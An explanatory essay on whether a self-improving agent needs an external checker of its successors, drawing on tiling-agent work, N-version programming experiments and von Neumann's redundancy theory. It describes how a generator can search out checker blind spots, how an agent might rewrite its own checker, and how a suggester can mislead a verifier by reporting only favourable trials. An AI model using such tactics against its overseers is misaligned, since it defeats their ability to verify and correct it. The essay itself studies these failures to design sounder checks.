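# Generate-and-check versus reliable self-generation: does a self-improving agent need an external verifier of its successors?

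## Two ways for an agent to build a successor it can trust

A self-improving agent is a program that can change its own code. The change may be as small as a faster sorting method, or it may replace everything. Either way, a different program runs afterward, so it is natural to think of the agent as building a successor that takes over from it. The successor can then build its own successor, so one decision to rewrite starts a line of descendants, most of which the original agent will never examine.

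An error in one system could persist in its successors. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, an essay on applying mathematical proofs about software to AI safety, describes how such an error could also grow. A small mismatch between an early system and its makers can widen as each system designs a more capable one, perhaps too fast for anyone to react.

An agent can try to build a successor it can trust in two broad ways. In a generate-and-check design, one process (the generator) proposes successors, and no proposal takes effect until a separate process (the checker) accepts it. In reliable self-generation, the process that produces successors is good enough to trust without a separate checker. The dispute is about whether a self-improving agent needs a checker and, if it does, whether the checker has to be outside the agent.

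### A program that rewrites its own planner

Suppose a program drives a robot around a warehouse. One routine, the planner, takes a map and a list of shelves and returns a route. Speed matters, but it matters more that the robot must never enter an aisle that staff have closed because people are working in it. The current planner tries every order of stops, which for ten stops means 3,628,800 orders, and discards any route through a closed aisle. This planner is safe but very slow, and the program is allowed to replace it.

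Under generate-and-check, the generator can write a new planner by any method, even by mutating the old code at random. The draft sits in a spare file and controls nothing while the checker examines it. The checker could, for example, run it on a thousand stored maps or require a proof that no route it returns can cross a closed aisle. If the draft passes, it replaces the old planner; otherwise the old planner stays and the generator tries again. As long as the checker makes no mistakes, a bad generator can only waste time.

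Under reliable self-generation, the program transforms the old planner using only steps that provably preserve the rule about closed aisles. It might store distances that the old code kept recomputing, or abandon a half-built route as soon as it grows longer than the best complete one. Both steps save time, and neither can send the robot down a closed aisle. The new planner goes live without inspection because anything the process can produce would pass. Trusting the result still depends on someone having established beforehand that the steps are safe.

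A checker can pass a bad successor, which is a false acceptance, or turn down a good one, which is a false rejection. For example, a new planner might be fast because it reads the list of closed aisles only once, at the start of the shift. No aisle closes partway through the day on any of the thousand stored maps, so the planner passes every test, goes live, and drives into an aisle that closed at noon. The checker could also reject a planner that is safe for a geometric reason its proof system cannot express. A false acceptance is worse because it puts a bad successor in charge of everything, including the next round of proposals, while a false rejection loses one improvement.

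A checker is sound if everything it accepts is good. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that rejects everything is sound. But an agent that uses such a checker never improves. It is hard to build a checker that is sound, or very nearly so, and still accepts useful changes.

The two designs are also more similar than they look. Viewed from outside, the generator and checker together are one process that produces good successors, which is the definition of reliable self-generation. This matters because the proposal that started the argument put both faculties inside one agent.

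### Where the dispute began

That proposal appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) drafted at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was replying to the argument that reliably benevolent AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own source code and break any constraints its makers had imposed. His first answer was that an AI with good goals would have no reason to edit them away, just as a person who does not want to kill would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable.

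That leaves mistakes, which Yudkowsky addressed with an example from chip design. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after shipping it, so engineers prove the design correct in advance. A human engineer chooses the next intermediate result to aim for, a complex theorem-proving program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the complex program. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might combine these abilities when it modified its own code, inventing large designs and also verifying its steps with extreme reliability. He offered this as one way such an AI might keep its goals stable through many self-modifications, and pointed to a related 2003 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He did not settle whether the verifying part would need protection from the inventing part.

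Seven years later, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) announced a draft paper that treated the idea mathematically, based on research Yudkowsky had done with Marcello Herreshoff. A tiling agent approves successors of its own design, so the pattern can repeat without end, like tiles on a floor. The case for proof was that testing on samples leaves a new chance of disaster at every rewrite, and these chances add up over a billion rewrites. The difficulty was Löb's theorem, a result in logic that obstructs an agent from certifying a successor that reasons the way it does. Critics sometimes missed the limits Yudkowsky placed on the case for proof. He thought something like proof might suit certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, while the changes take place inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. He also said that a realistic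 AI would look very different from the one in the paper.

In the public discussion below the announcement, Yudkowsky called the generate-and-check arrangement "verifier-suggester separation" (the suggester is the generator). As an example of what a formal model lets people say, he said that the separation will not work for agents that weigh probabilities, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. Logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so a valid proof is valid no matter who found it or why. But new evidence can reverse a probabilistic judgment, so a suggester that picks which facts to present can mislead an honest judge. If that is right, the assurance that an untrusted generator can only waste time holds for proofs but may not hold for much else.

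Many commenters were unconvinced. A graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI could prove its self-modifications safe, or would need to, and suspected that other kinds of guarantee would do. He also objected that the model separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, when ordinary learning programs modify themselves all the time. Another commenter answered by distinguishing changes in memory from changes in rules, as a game of Tetris changes the blocks on the screen without changing how Tetris works. That distinction works for the warehouse robot but is harder to draw for a system whose learned contents govern how it thinks. Others pointed out that evolution produced human beings, who change themselves and mostly keep their goals without proving anything. Yudkowsky replied that humans do not make billions of sequential changes to themselves, so they are no evidence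 that human-quality reasoning would survive that many.

### Four meanings of "external"

Some of this disagreement is real, but some comes from the word "external", which can mean at least four things when applied to a checker.

"External" can mean merely that the checker is a different program from the generator. The chip engineers' verifier is external in this sense even if it runs on the same machine as the theorem prover. This separation allows the checker to be simple. *A self-verifying theorem prover* addresses the old question of who verifies the verifier, starting with a proof checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. This checker is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by reading it and making an ordinary mathematical argument, which nobody could do for a powerful prover.

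It can also mean that the checker has a different origin, such as different authors or training data. Suppose one programmer wrote both the generator and the checker for the warehouse, and wrongly believed that aisles only close between shifts. The checker would then approve the planner that reads the list once a day. This is a common-cause failure, in which one mistake makes several parts fail together. Making the checker simpler doesn't prevent this, because even a short program can rely on a false belief.

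A checker with different information has seen something the generator has not, such as secret test maps or the log of last year's accidents. This checker could be a second copy of the generator, because a copy that has watched the new planner run for a week can judge it better than the copy that wrote it. A checker can also know less than the generator, as when a human inspector has to approve a planner she cannot understand.

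Finally, "external" can mean that the agent cannot change the checker. A fixed checker may be part of the agent, but successors cannot alter or replace it. A watchdog is a checker outside the agent, on hardware the agent cannot modify. This matters because an agent that can rewrite its planner may also be able to rewrite its checker, and an editable checker ends up evaluating its own replacement.

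The four properties come apart in practice:

| Arrangement | Different program | Different origin | Different information | Out of the agent's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator reads over its own draft | no | no | no | no |
| A small proof checker by the same authors, stored with the rest of the code | yes | no | no | no |
| The same proof checker in read-only memory | yes | no | no | yes |
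| Another team's checker and secret maps, in a folder the agent can write to | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Inspectors who try out each planner in a test hall before installing it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

People often mistake an argument about one column for an argument about another. The murder pill argument, for example, applies only to the last column. An agent that has good goals and understands what its checker is for has no motive to disable the checker, so locking it away guards only against accidents. That may be a fair reason to think the lock is redundant, but it is no reason to do without a second program or a second team.

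A lock also protects less than it seems to. One participant in the 2013 discussion proposed an AI whose reasoning and decision procedures could never change, while its beliefs could, and immediately noticed the problem that the fixed goal is defined in terms of those changeable beliefs. The same problem arises in the warehouse. Suppose a watchdog on a sealed chip vetoes any planner that routes through a closed aisle, but reads the list of closed aisles from a file that the robot's own program maintains. A corrupt file would then defeat the watchdog without anyone touching the chip.

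### What the checker is checking for

"Good successor" has been doing a lot of work so far, and it too can mean different things.

The easiest property to check is that the successor performs better. The checker can run both planners on many maps and compare the routes. If it gets this slightly wrong, the robot will be slightly slow, and somebody will notice. Yudkowsky's objection to statistical testing applied only to changes that could end in catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals.

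Checking that the successor keeps the same goals is much harder, because goals are not stored in one place. The new planner might keep the old scoring formula exactly but feed it a different notion of "closed", and a line-by-line comparison of the formula would miss the change. Keeping the same goals is also only useful if they were right to begin with. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where the code does not work the way its makers think, from philosophical failure, where they built the wrong thing and it works. A checker that compares each successor with its predecessor may catch technical failures, but it will approve successors that inherit a philosophical one.

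The checker may instead look only for catastrophe. This is a weaker requirement, but it can still be good engineering. As Yudkowsky observed, it is acceptable to calculate that a bridge will hold at least 30 tons without working out the exact weight at which it fails. Such a checker doesn't have to assess whether the new planner is any good, so it will accept one that leaves the robot in its dock all day. It may also accept a planner with altered goals, as long as those goals don't lead to a disaster on its list.

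A scenario from the 2013 discussion shows why it matters to keep these properties separate. Benja Fallenstein, one of the participants, imagined an AI with a tendency to wirehead, or seize control of its own reward signal instead of doing its job. Human operators might step in every 50,000 rewrites or so to fix it, until the AI worked out how to modify itself stably. These operators are external in every sense in the table, but they check only whether the AI still functions, which does nothing to correct its goals. Fallenstein concluded that the AI could reach superintelligence this way with whatever values it happened to have when it solved stable self-modification.

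### The question in answerable form

Whether a self-improving agent needs an external verifier depends on which property its successors must have and over how many generations. Once these are fixed, there is some probability that the generator alone will produce at least one successor that lacks the property, and another, presumably lower, that such a successor will be accepted when a given kind of checker is used. The checker is worth adding if it lowers the risk more than the same effort spent on the generator would, and if it still accepts enough improvements to make the agent worth running. The claim that the agent *needs* a checker is stronger. It means that no generator anyone has the resources to build would make the risk low enough by itself.

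## How much reliability a separate checker adds

Suppose the warehouse program's generator proposes a million planners, and one in a thousand would send the robot down a closed aisle. The checker passes 1% of these bad planners and 90% of the good ones. It accepts 10 of the 1,000 bad planners and 899,100 of the 999,000 good ones, so about 1.1 in 100,000 deployed planners are bad.

In general, let b be the share of the generator's proposals that are bad, α the chance that the checker passes a bad one, and β the chance that it passes a good one. Bad successors then make up this share of everything the checker accepts:

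b·α / (b·α + (1 − b)·β)

In the example, a planner is bad with probability b = 0.001, and the checker accepts bad planners with probability α = 0.01 and good ones with probability β = 0.9. Before the check, the odds that a planner is bad are b to 1 − b. Passing the check multiplies those odds by α/β, which here is 1/90. Rejecting many planners therefore doesn't improve reliability unless the checker accepts good planners at a higher rate than bad ones. A checker that rejected 99% of planners at random would have α = β = 0.01, and one in a thousand of the planners it accepted would still be bad.

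The formula also limits how bad the generator can be. If nine in ten of its planners were bad, one in eleven planners that the same checker accepted would be bad. To bring that rate back down to 1.1 in 100,000, the checker could pass only about one in 900,000 bad planners.

A better generator that has no checker and produces a bad planner 1.1 times in 100,000 is as safe as the original pair. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the generator's, the choice between the two arrangements depends only on which takes less work. Writing a program that inspects routes may be easy, or fixing the one bug behind most of the bad planners may be easier. The checker also rejects a tenth of the good planners, so the generator has to do more work for each improvement.

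Showing that a generator and checker are reliable together takes far less testing than showing that a generator is equally reliable alone. To be 95% confident that a lone generator's error rate is below 1.1 in 100,000, engineers would have to examine about 270,000 of its planners without finding a bad one. With a checker, about 3,000 planners without a bad one would show that b, the generator's error rate, is below 0.001, and 300 bad planners, all rejected, would show that α, the share of bad planners the checker passes, is below 0.01. But engineers can only combine these results if α is the same for the bad planners this generator produces as for the 300 tested, and if the generator is not searching for planners that the checker wrongly passes.

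### When both have the same blind spot

So far the checker has had a 1% chance of missing any bad planner, whatever was wrong with it. Suppose instead that a tenth of the bad planners come from a mistake that is also built into the checker, such as the assumption that aisles only close between shifts. The checker passes all of these and 1% of the rest. Its effective α is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the share of bad planners among those accepted rises to about 1.2 in 10,000, eleven times the earlier figure.

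The obvious remedies do little. If engineers perfected the checker outside the blind spot, the share of accepted planners that are bad would fall only to 1.1 in 10,000. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot would make things slightly worse, because it would reject 10% of the good planners that reached it but only 8% of the bad ones. A better generator may not help either. If engineers cut its errors tenfold by removing only mistakes the checker would have caught anyway, every remaining bad planner would be in the blind spot, and the share would still be 1.1 in 10,000.

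A blind spot also undermines the separate tests of generator and checker. If the testers who prepare the 300 bad planners believe that aisles only close between shifts, none of their planners will contain that mistake, and the checker will look excellent. Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is very high, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Showing that generator and checker almost never fail together takes about as many trials as testing the combination directly, and the separate tests were supposed to avoid running that many.

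### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The classic evidence on how common shared blind spots are in practice comes from a 1986 article by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams independently write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side and the majority answer is used, so each program in effect checks the others. Engineers already used versions of this idea in safety systems. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two traffic-control programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

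Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results along the way. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson corrected. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using one set for all of them could have filtered out faults the programs shared.

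They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. A shared teacher or classroom could not explain this, because the common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

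One pair of programs shows how badly a seemingly reliable checker can do. Program 20, from California, failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but it failed on all 323 inputs where program 8, from Virginia, failed. Anyone who used program 20 to check program 8 would have had a wrong reference answer every time program 8 was wrong, although they might still have noticed a problem if the two wrong answers differed. Other pairs shared far fewer failures. Program 9, also from Virginia, failed 53 times, and only two of those failures coincided with a failure of any Californian program.

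About half of the faults involved more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the second's inputs. But a common mistake does not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers at limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

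Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. The students had named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult. Another possibility was that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, thoroughly debugging both a generator and its checker might not make them more independent.

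### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming objected, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them angrily in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their account is therefore partisan, but it gives the numbers needed to judge much of the argument.

The critics said that the students had worked casually on a small problem and had not tested their programs enough. A stricter process at UCLA had produced six programs with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because some of their own programs had failed together due to seemingly unrelated faults in quite different parts of the code. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for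 independent failure, and they pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, examined 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one used at UCLA. According to Knight and Leveson, this study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also found that the failures were not independent. The critics could still have been right that a better process reduces shared failures, since nobody had run a controlled comparison.

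Voting can still be useful despite both results, and Knight and Leveson denied having claimed otherwise. In their experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs voting, about a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have failed only about once in a million inputs, so shared failures made its failure rate almost forty times higher than the theory predicted.

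Cost used to be another objection, since N versions cost about N times as much as one, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts in Python, Rust and Pascal, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected if they failed independently. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs treated the smallest circle that contains three points as the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

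Voting helped here too, reducing the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the failures by individual programs, and the two other programs in its group could outvote it if they didn't fail on the same inputs. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of the group makes.

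### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Voting came to software from hardware, where the theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed in 1956), he asked how a machine could give reliable answers if each of its parts sometimes fails. Without correction, errors accumulate. For example, a memory cell with a small chance of flipping at every cycle eventually holds a value unrelated to the original.

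His simplest remedy was to build the machine three times and feed the three answers into a part that outputs the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority part can also malfunction, with probability ε, and turn a right result into a wrong one or the reverse. The final answer is therefore wrong with probability:

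ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Even if the three copies are perfect (η = 0), the answer is still wrong with probability ε, because the system cannot be more reliable than the last part its answer passes through. If ε is small, repeated triplication brings the error to about ε + 3ε² at best, so parts that fail 1% of the time give a final error of about 1.03%. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting eventually makes the answer no better than a coin toss.

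The same floor applies to a panel of checkers. Suppose three independent checkers each pass 1% of bad planners and the majority decides. Their combined α is about 0.0003 if a perfect mechanism counts the votes. If the counter is wrong once in a thousand times, α is about 0.0013, and most of that comes from the counter. Even a hundred checkers couldn't bring it below 0.001. Adding a device to check the counter doesn't remove the floor either, because that device is then the last part, and its own errors go unchecked.

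Von Neumann's multiplexed machine avoids relying on a single last part by carrying each signal, including the answer, on a bundle of thousands of wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Banks of parts along the way push a slightly degraded bundle back toward all on or all off, so a few failures don't matter. If each part fails 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires still malfunctions about 3% of the time per operation, but with 10,000 wires the chance is below one in a billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 times as many lines to run for eight hours between errors. According to a recollection in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was also unhappy that the design required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

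A self-improving agent eventually has to either install the successor or leave the old code running, so it cannot keep its answer spread over a bundle. The part that turns the verdict into that action again sets a floor on the system's error rate. This is a good reason to make that part very simple, and to put more effort into its reliability than into adding another member to the panel.

The construction also requires failures to be independent. Von Neumann scrambled the wires between stages to keep errors from becoming correlated, and warned that otherwise a machine might perpetuate its own mistakes. He admitted that giving every part the same fixed chance of failure was unrealistic. Independence is often a fair assumption for parts that wear out, but copies of one design share its faults. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all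 three parts of a triply redundant system. If three copies of the warehouse checker have the blind spot from earlier, their combined α is still just over 0.1, even if their votes are counted perfectly.

### Which differences between generator and checker help

Different origins help somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. They then simulated voting and measured how much of the improvement expected from independent failures it actually delivered. A score of 1 would mean all of it. For groups of five programs, the scores were:

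| What varied | Same for all five programs | Not the same for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using more than one model makes the biggest difference, but even then voting delivers less than half of the possible improvement. Shared failures were also more pronounced on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, and these rare and extreme inputs are where a checker is most needed. Many of the models were small or old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

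A different method should help more, but only if it differs substantially. One of Nogueira and colleagues' prompts asked for unconventional solutions, but this hardly changed which inputs the programs failed on. The programs were all still solving the same problem and running into the same difficulties. A checker can often solve an easier problem. To check a route, it only has to follow the route and compare each aisle with the list of closed ones. This requires no planning, so someone writing the checker may avoid mistakes that everyone writing a planner makes.

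The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since the experiments compared programs that did the same job. Knight and Leveson also cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suspected that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. A test suite may therefore contain the same misunderstanding as the program it checks, even though testing seems to be a different method.

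Some mistakes can only be caught with different information. If the checker that follows each route uses a list from the start of the shift, it will approve a trip through an aisle that closed at noon, so it needs a list that staff update during the shift. The coding agents had a milder version of this problem. The original specification left open two ways of comparing angles, which give different answers when an angle is very close to the limit. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used one way and the reference program used the other, so Ron and colleagues counted the disagreements as failures. Even a careful checker can't determine from the specification which way its author meant, so somebody has to ask the author.

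This suggests where to spend money on a checker. A second model or team is easy to add and gives a real but limited improvement. A different method or a new source of information can remove a particular blind spot, if someone has identified it. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways all their backups could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups fail differently. For the warehouse, that would mean listing the assumptions the planner and the checker share, starting with when aisles close, and finding out whether they are true.

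## Whether a checker adds optimisation pressure

The warehouse checker's error rates hold only if the generator is not searching for planners that the checker wrongly passes. But a program that keeps writing planners until the checker accepts one is searching for planners that pass, even if nobody designed it to. The longer it searches, the more the result depends on what the checker lets through. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this search favours planners that pass. It can be argued that a separate checker adds no pressure that a generator couldn't supply by itself, and also that it can add so much that it selects for planners it wrongly passes.

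### Measuring selection in bits

A checker that passes a share s of proposals adds log₂(1/s) bits of selection pressure. A checker that passes half adds one bit, and one that passes 90% adds about 0.15 bits. A checker that passes 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits, but the generator then has to write about 1,024 proposals for each one that passes, and every further bit doubles that number.

The generator often supplies far more selection than the checker. Suppose only one in 2⁵⁰⁰ random files of the right length is a working planner, so picking one out takes 500 bits of selection. A generator that writes working planners nine times out of ten supplies 499.85 of those bits, and a checker that discards all of the generator's failures and nothing else supplies the other 0.15.

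A check that rejects planners at random improves nothing, however many bits it applies, but the number of bits limits how much any check can change the mix of planners. If a share s of planners passes, no kind of planner can be more than 1/s times as common among those that pass as it was before the check. With 90% passing, good planners become at most 1.11 times as common, and the same limit applies to planners with any particular hidden flaw. With one in 1,024 passing, either could become up to 1,024 times as common.

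That ceiling does not apply to making an outcome rarer. If one draft in a thousand would enter a closed aisle, a perfect check that rejects only those drafts adds 0.0014 bits of optimisation pressure. A checker can therefore veto rare disasters with almost no optimisation pressure, but it must add a great deal to find rare improvements.

### A generator and a checker make a generator

Together, the warehouse generator and its checker form a generator that releases only the planners that pass. Suppose the original generator proposes planner x with probability G(x), and a share s of its proposals pass. Then a released planner is x with probability G(x)/s if x passes, and zero otherwise. A single program could in principle produce planners with exactly these probabilities, and nobody could tell its planners from the pair's.

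A checker also adds no optimisation pressure if the generator already aims to meet the checker's criterion and always succeeds. If the generator tests every draft on the thousand stored maps and deletes the failures, a checker with the same maps will pass every remaining draft and contribute zero bits of selection. The checker then only protects against a fault in the generator's own test.

Both points are correct, but they leave out how much computation the search takes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a standard example from cryptography. Someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks for the primes, given only the product. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. A loop that guesses 1,000-digit numbers and tests whether they divide the product is in principle a factoring program, and its test supplies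 about 3,300 bits of selection, but it would need roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses.

So the equivalence doesn't mean that the single generator can be built. Even when checking is easy, the search can be hard, and the checker is useful only if the generator comes close often enough to make the search feasible.

### Is it easier to recognise a good design than to find one?

Many tasks are clearly easier to check than to do. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. The essay connects this asymmetry to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores its attempts receive. A reliable check can supply those scores even if nobody knows how to do the task well.

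Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued that checking is much easier than generating in almost every field of research and development. It is easier to test a new graphics chip than to design one, and easier to check that a physical theory explains the known phenomena than to come up with the theory. If he is right, people could safely hand a lot of work to AI systems, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI do what people want.

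Some of the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from computer science, where most researchers believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that many problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution. But the conjecture only concerns problems whose answers are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. For some tasks, generating is easier. For example, it's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

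The usual reply is that a checker doesn't have to judge every program, because it can reject any that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can refuse one so close to six inches that only a precise instrument could settle it. A competent generator can respond with a simpler program or a bigger pile. This is a sensible use of false rejection, but it relies on programs that seem certain to stop actually stopping. A generator working against the checker would look for a program that seems certain to stop but doesn't.

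The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejected Christiano's view even for cases with no deliberate deception. He claimed that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, his neck sometimes hurt, and he only realised much later that his chair, desk and screen held it at a bad angle. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth expected alignment research done by AI to have the same problem, because the people commissioning it would not know what to look for.

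Critics commenting on Wentworth's post objected that he had refuted the claim that checking is easy, when the claim was only that checking is easier than generating. A person who overlooks a defect in a chair would probably not build a better chair from scratch. Wentworth replied that some properties of any product are easy to check, but that a single property that is necessary for survival and hard to verify can block the whole arrangement.

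This reply is a strong objection to relying on the checker alone, but it also applies to most generators, because people who can't recognise a safe successor will have trouble establishing that a generator reliably produces safe ones. The exception is a generator that only makes changes its designers understand. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that a person generating something can stick to designs they understand well, while a person verifying may have to deal with whatever somebody else produces. For the warehouse robot, a generator restricted to storing repeated calculations could be easier to trust than a checker that has to judge every kind of planner.

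A critic that looks for flaws can help a checker with hard cases. Showing that a large program has no security hole is very difficult, but anyone who finds one can demonstrate it by breaking in, and the checker then only has to confirm the demonstration. Skeptics object that nobody would notice flaws that no critic could explain, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. They also note that juries make mistakes even though each side's lawyers point out errors in the other side's case. One could study this problem by looking for flaws that take reviewers ten or a hundred hours to confirm after someone has pointed them out. For software, a working attack proves that a flaw exists even if the reviewer can't follow the explanation.

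### How selection multiplies the checker's mistakes

A stronger claim, quoted in the discussion of Wentworth's post, is that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is basically perfect. This seems plainly false in ordinary life, where people benefit enormously from products they could never make and can judge only roughly. It is closer to the truth when the checker has to select very strongly among candidates.

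Suppose a generator produces one real improvement in every million drafts. The checker accepts that improvement, wrongly accepts 100 bad drafts, and correctly rejects the other 999,899. It is right 99.99% of the time, but 100 of the 101 drafts it accepts, or about 99%, are bad.

The same checker would do extremely well with a better generator. If 999 drafts in 1,000 were good and the checker still passed one bad draft in 10,000, only about one accepted planner in ten million would be bad. The checker would then supply almost no selection, compared with over 13 bits in the first case. To get the share of bad planners down to 1% in the first case, engineers would have to make the checker's false acceptances about 10,000 times rarer.

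More searching can even make the result worse. Suppose the checker measures how long each planner's routes take, and the program installs the fastest planner that never enters a closed aisle. One draft in a thousand has a bug that makes it return an empty route. An empty route takes no time and enters no aisles, so the buggy planner beats every honest one:

| Drafts compared | Selection | Chance that a planner with the bug wins |
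|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 10% |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 64% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | over 99.99% |

A program that compared ten drafts would usually get a slightly better planner. If it compared 10,000, it would almost certainly get one that never lets the robot leave its dock. This bug is easy to fix once somebody has seen it, but the next one might be harder to notice.

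Fresh tests are a good defense against luck. A planner that fails on 1% of maps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 maps chosen at random, so of a million such planners, about 43 would pass. With 1,833 maps, the expected number falls to about 0.01. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of drafts, but 69 more maps cancel the effect. The defense therefore needs few extra maps, provided that the drafts don't depend on the test maps and the failures occur on maps like those in the test. If no aisle on any map closes during a shift, adding maps will not catch the planner that reads the list only in the morning.

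The calculation also assumes that the generator doesn't learn from the checker. Suppose it does, and its next million drafts are variations on the 101 that passed. If the variations keep the traits of their originals, about 99% of them are bad planners that pass. The checker then rejects almost nothing, so it adds almost no selection pressure, as with any generator that optimises for the checker's criterion. Someone who looked only at the acceptance rate would think the generator had greatly improved.

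### Why proofs are different from probabilities

The danger disappears if the false acceptance rate is exactly zero, and proof comes closer to this than any other kind of check. Because logic is monotonic, nothing the generator left out can invalidate a correct proof, and it doesn't matter how many attempts the generator took to find it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents uses this property to separate the generator (the "suggester") from the checker (the "verifier").

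A bug in the proof checker would bring the danger back, since a long enough search might find it. So would a false premise.

Probabilistic reasoning lacks this protection, and leaving out evidence can reverse a verdict. Suppose a verifier starts with even odds that a new planner is safe, and the suggester has run 20 independent trials. Each good result doubles the odds of safety and each bad result halves them. Five trials went well and 15 went badly, so the odds of safety given the full record are 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. If the suggester reports only the five good results, and the verifier assumes there were no others, it calculates odds of 32 to 1, or about 97%. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but it is based on only the five good results instead of all 20.

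An agent that maximises expected utility is exposed to the same trick. It values an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so omitting one outcome can reverse its decision. Suppose a planner saves ten minutes a day but has a one in a thousand chance each day of causing an accident as bad as losing 100,000 minutes. On average, the agent loses 100 minutes a day to accidents, so the planner isn't worth installing. A suggester could make it look worthwhile, without saying anything false, by mentioning only the time saved.

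The verifier could try to work out what the suggester is hiding. If it knew that there had been 20 trials and that the suggester reports every good result, it could infer that the other 15 were bad. But this requires an accurate model of the suggester, which separating the two was meant to make unnecessary. The verifier would do better to run its own trials, chosen after the suggester has committed to a planner. This prevents the suggester from hiding results, but it doesn't help with a danger that neither of them has thought to test for.

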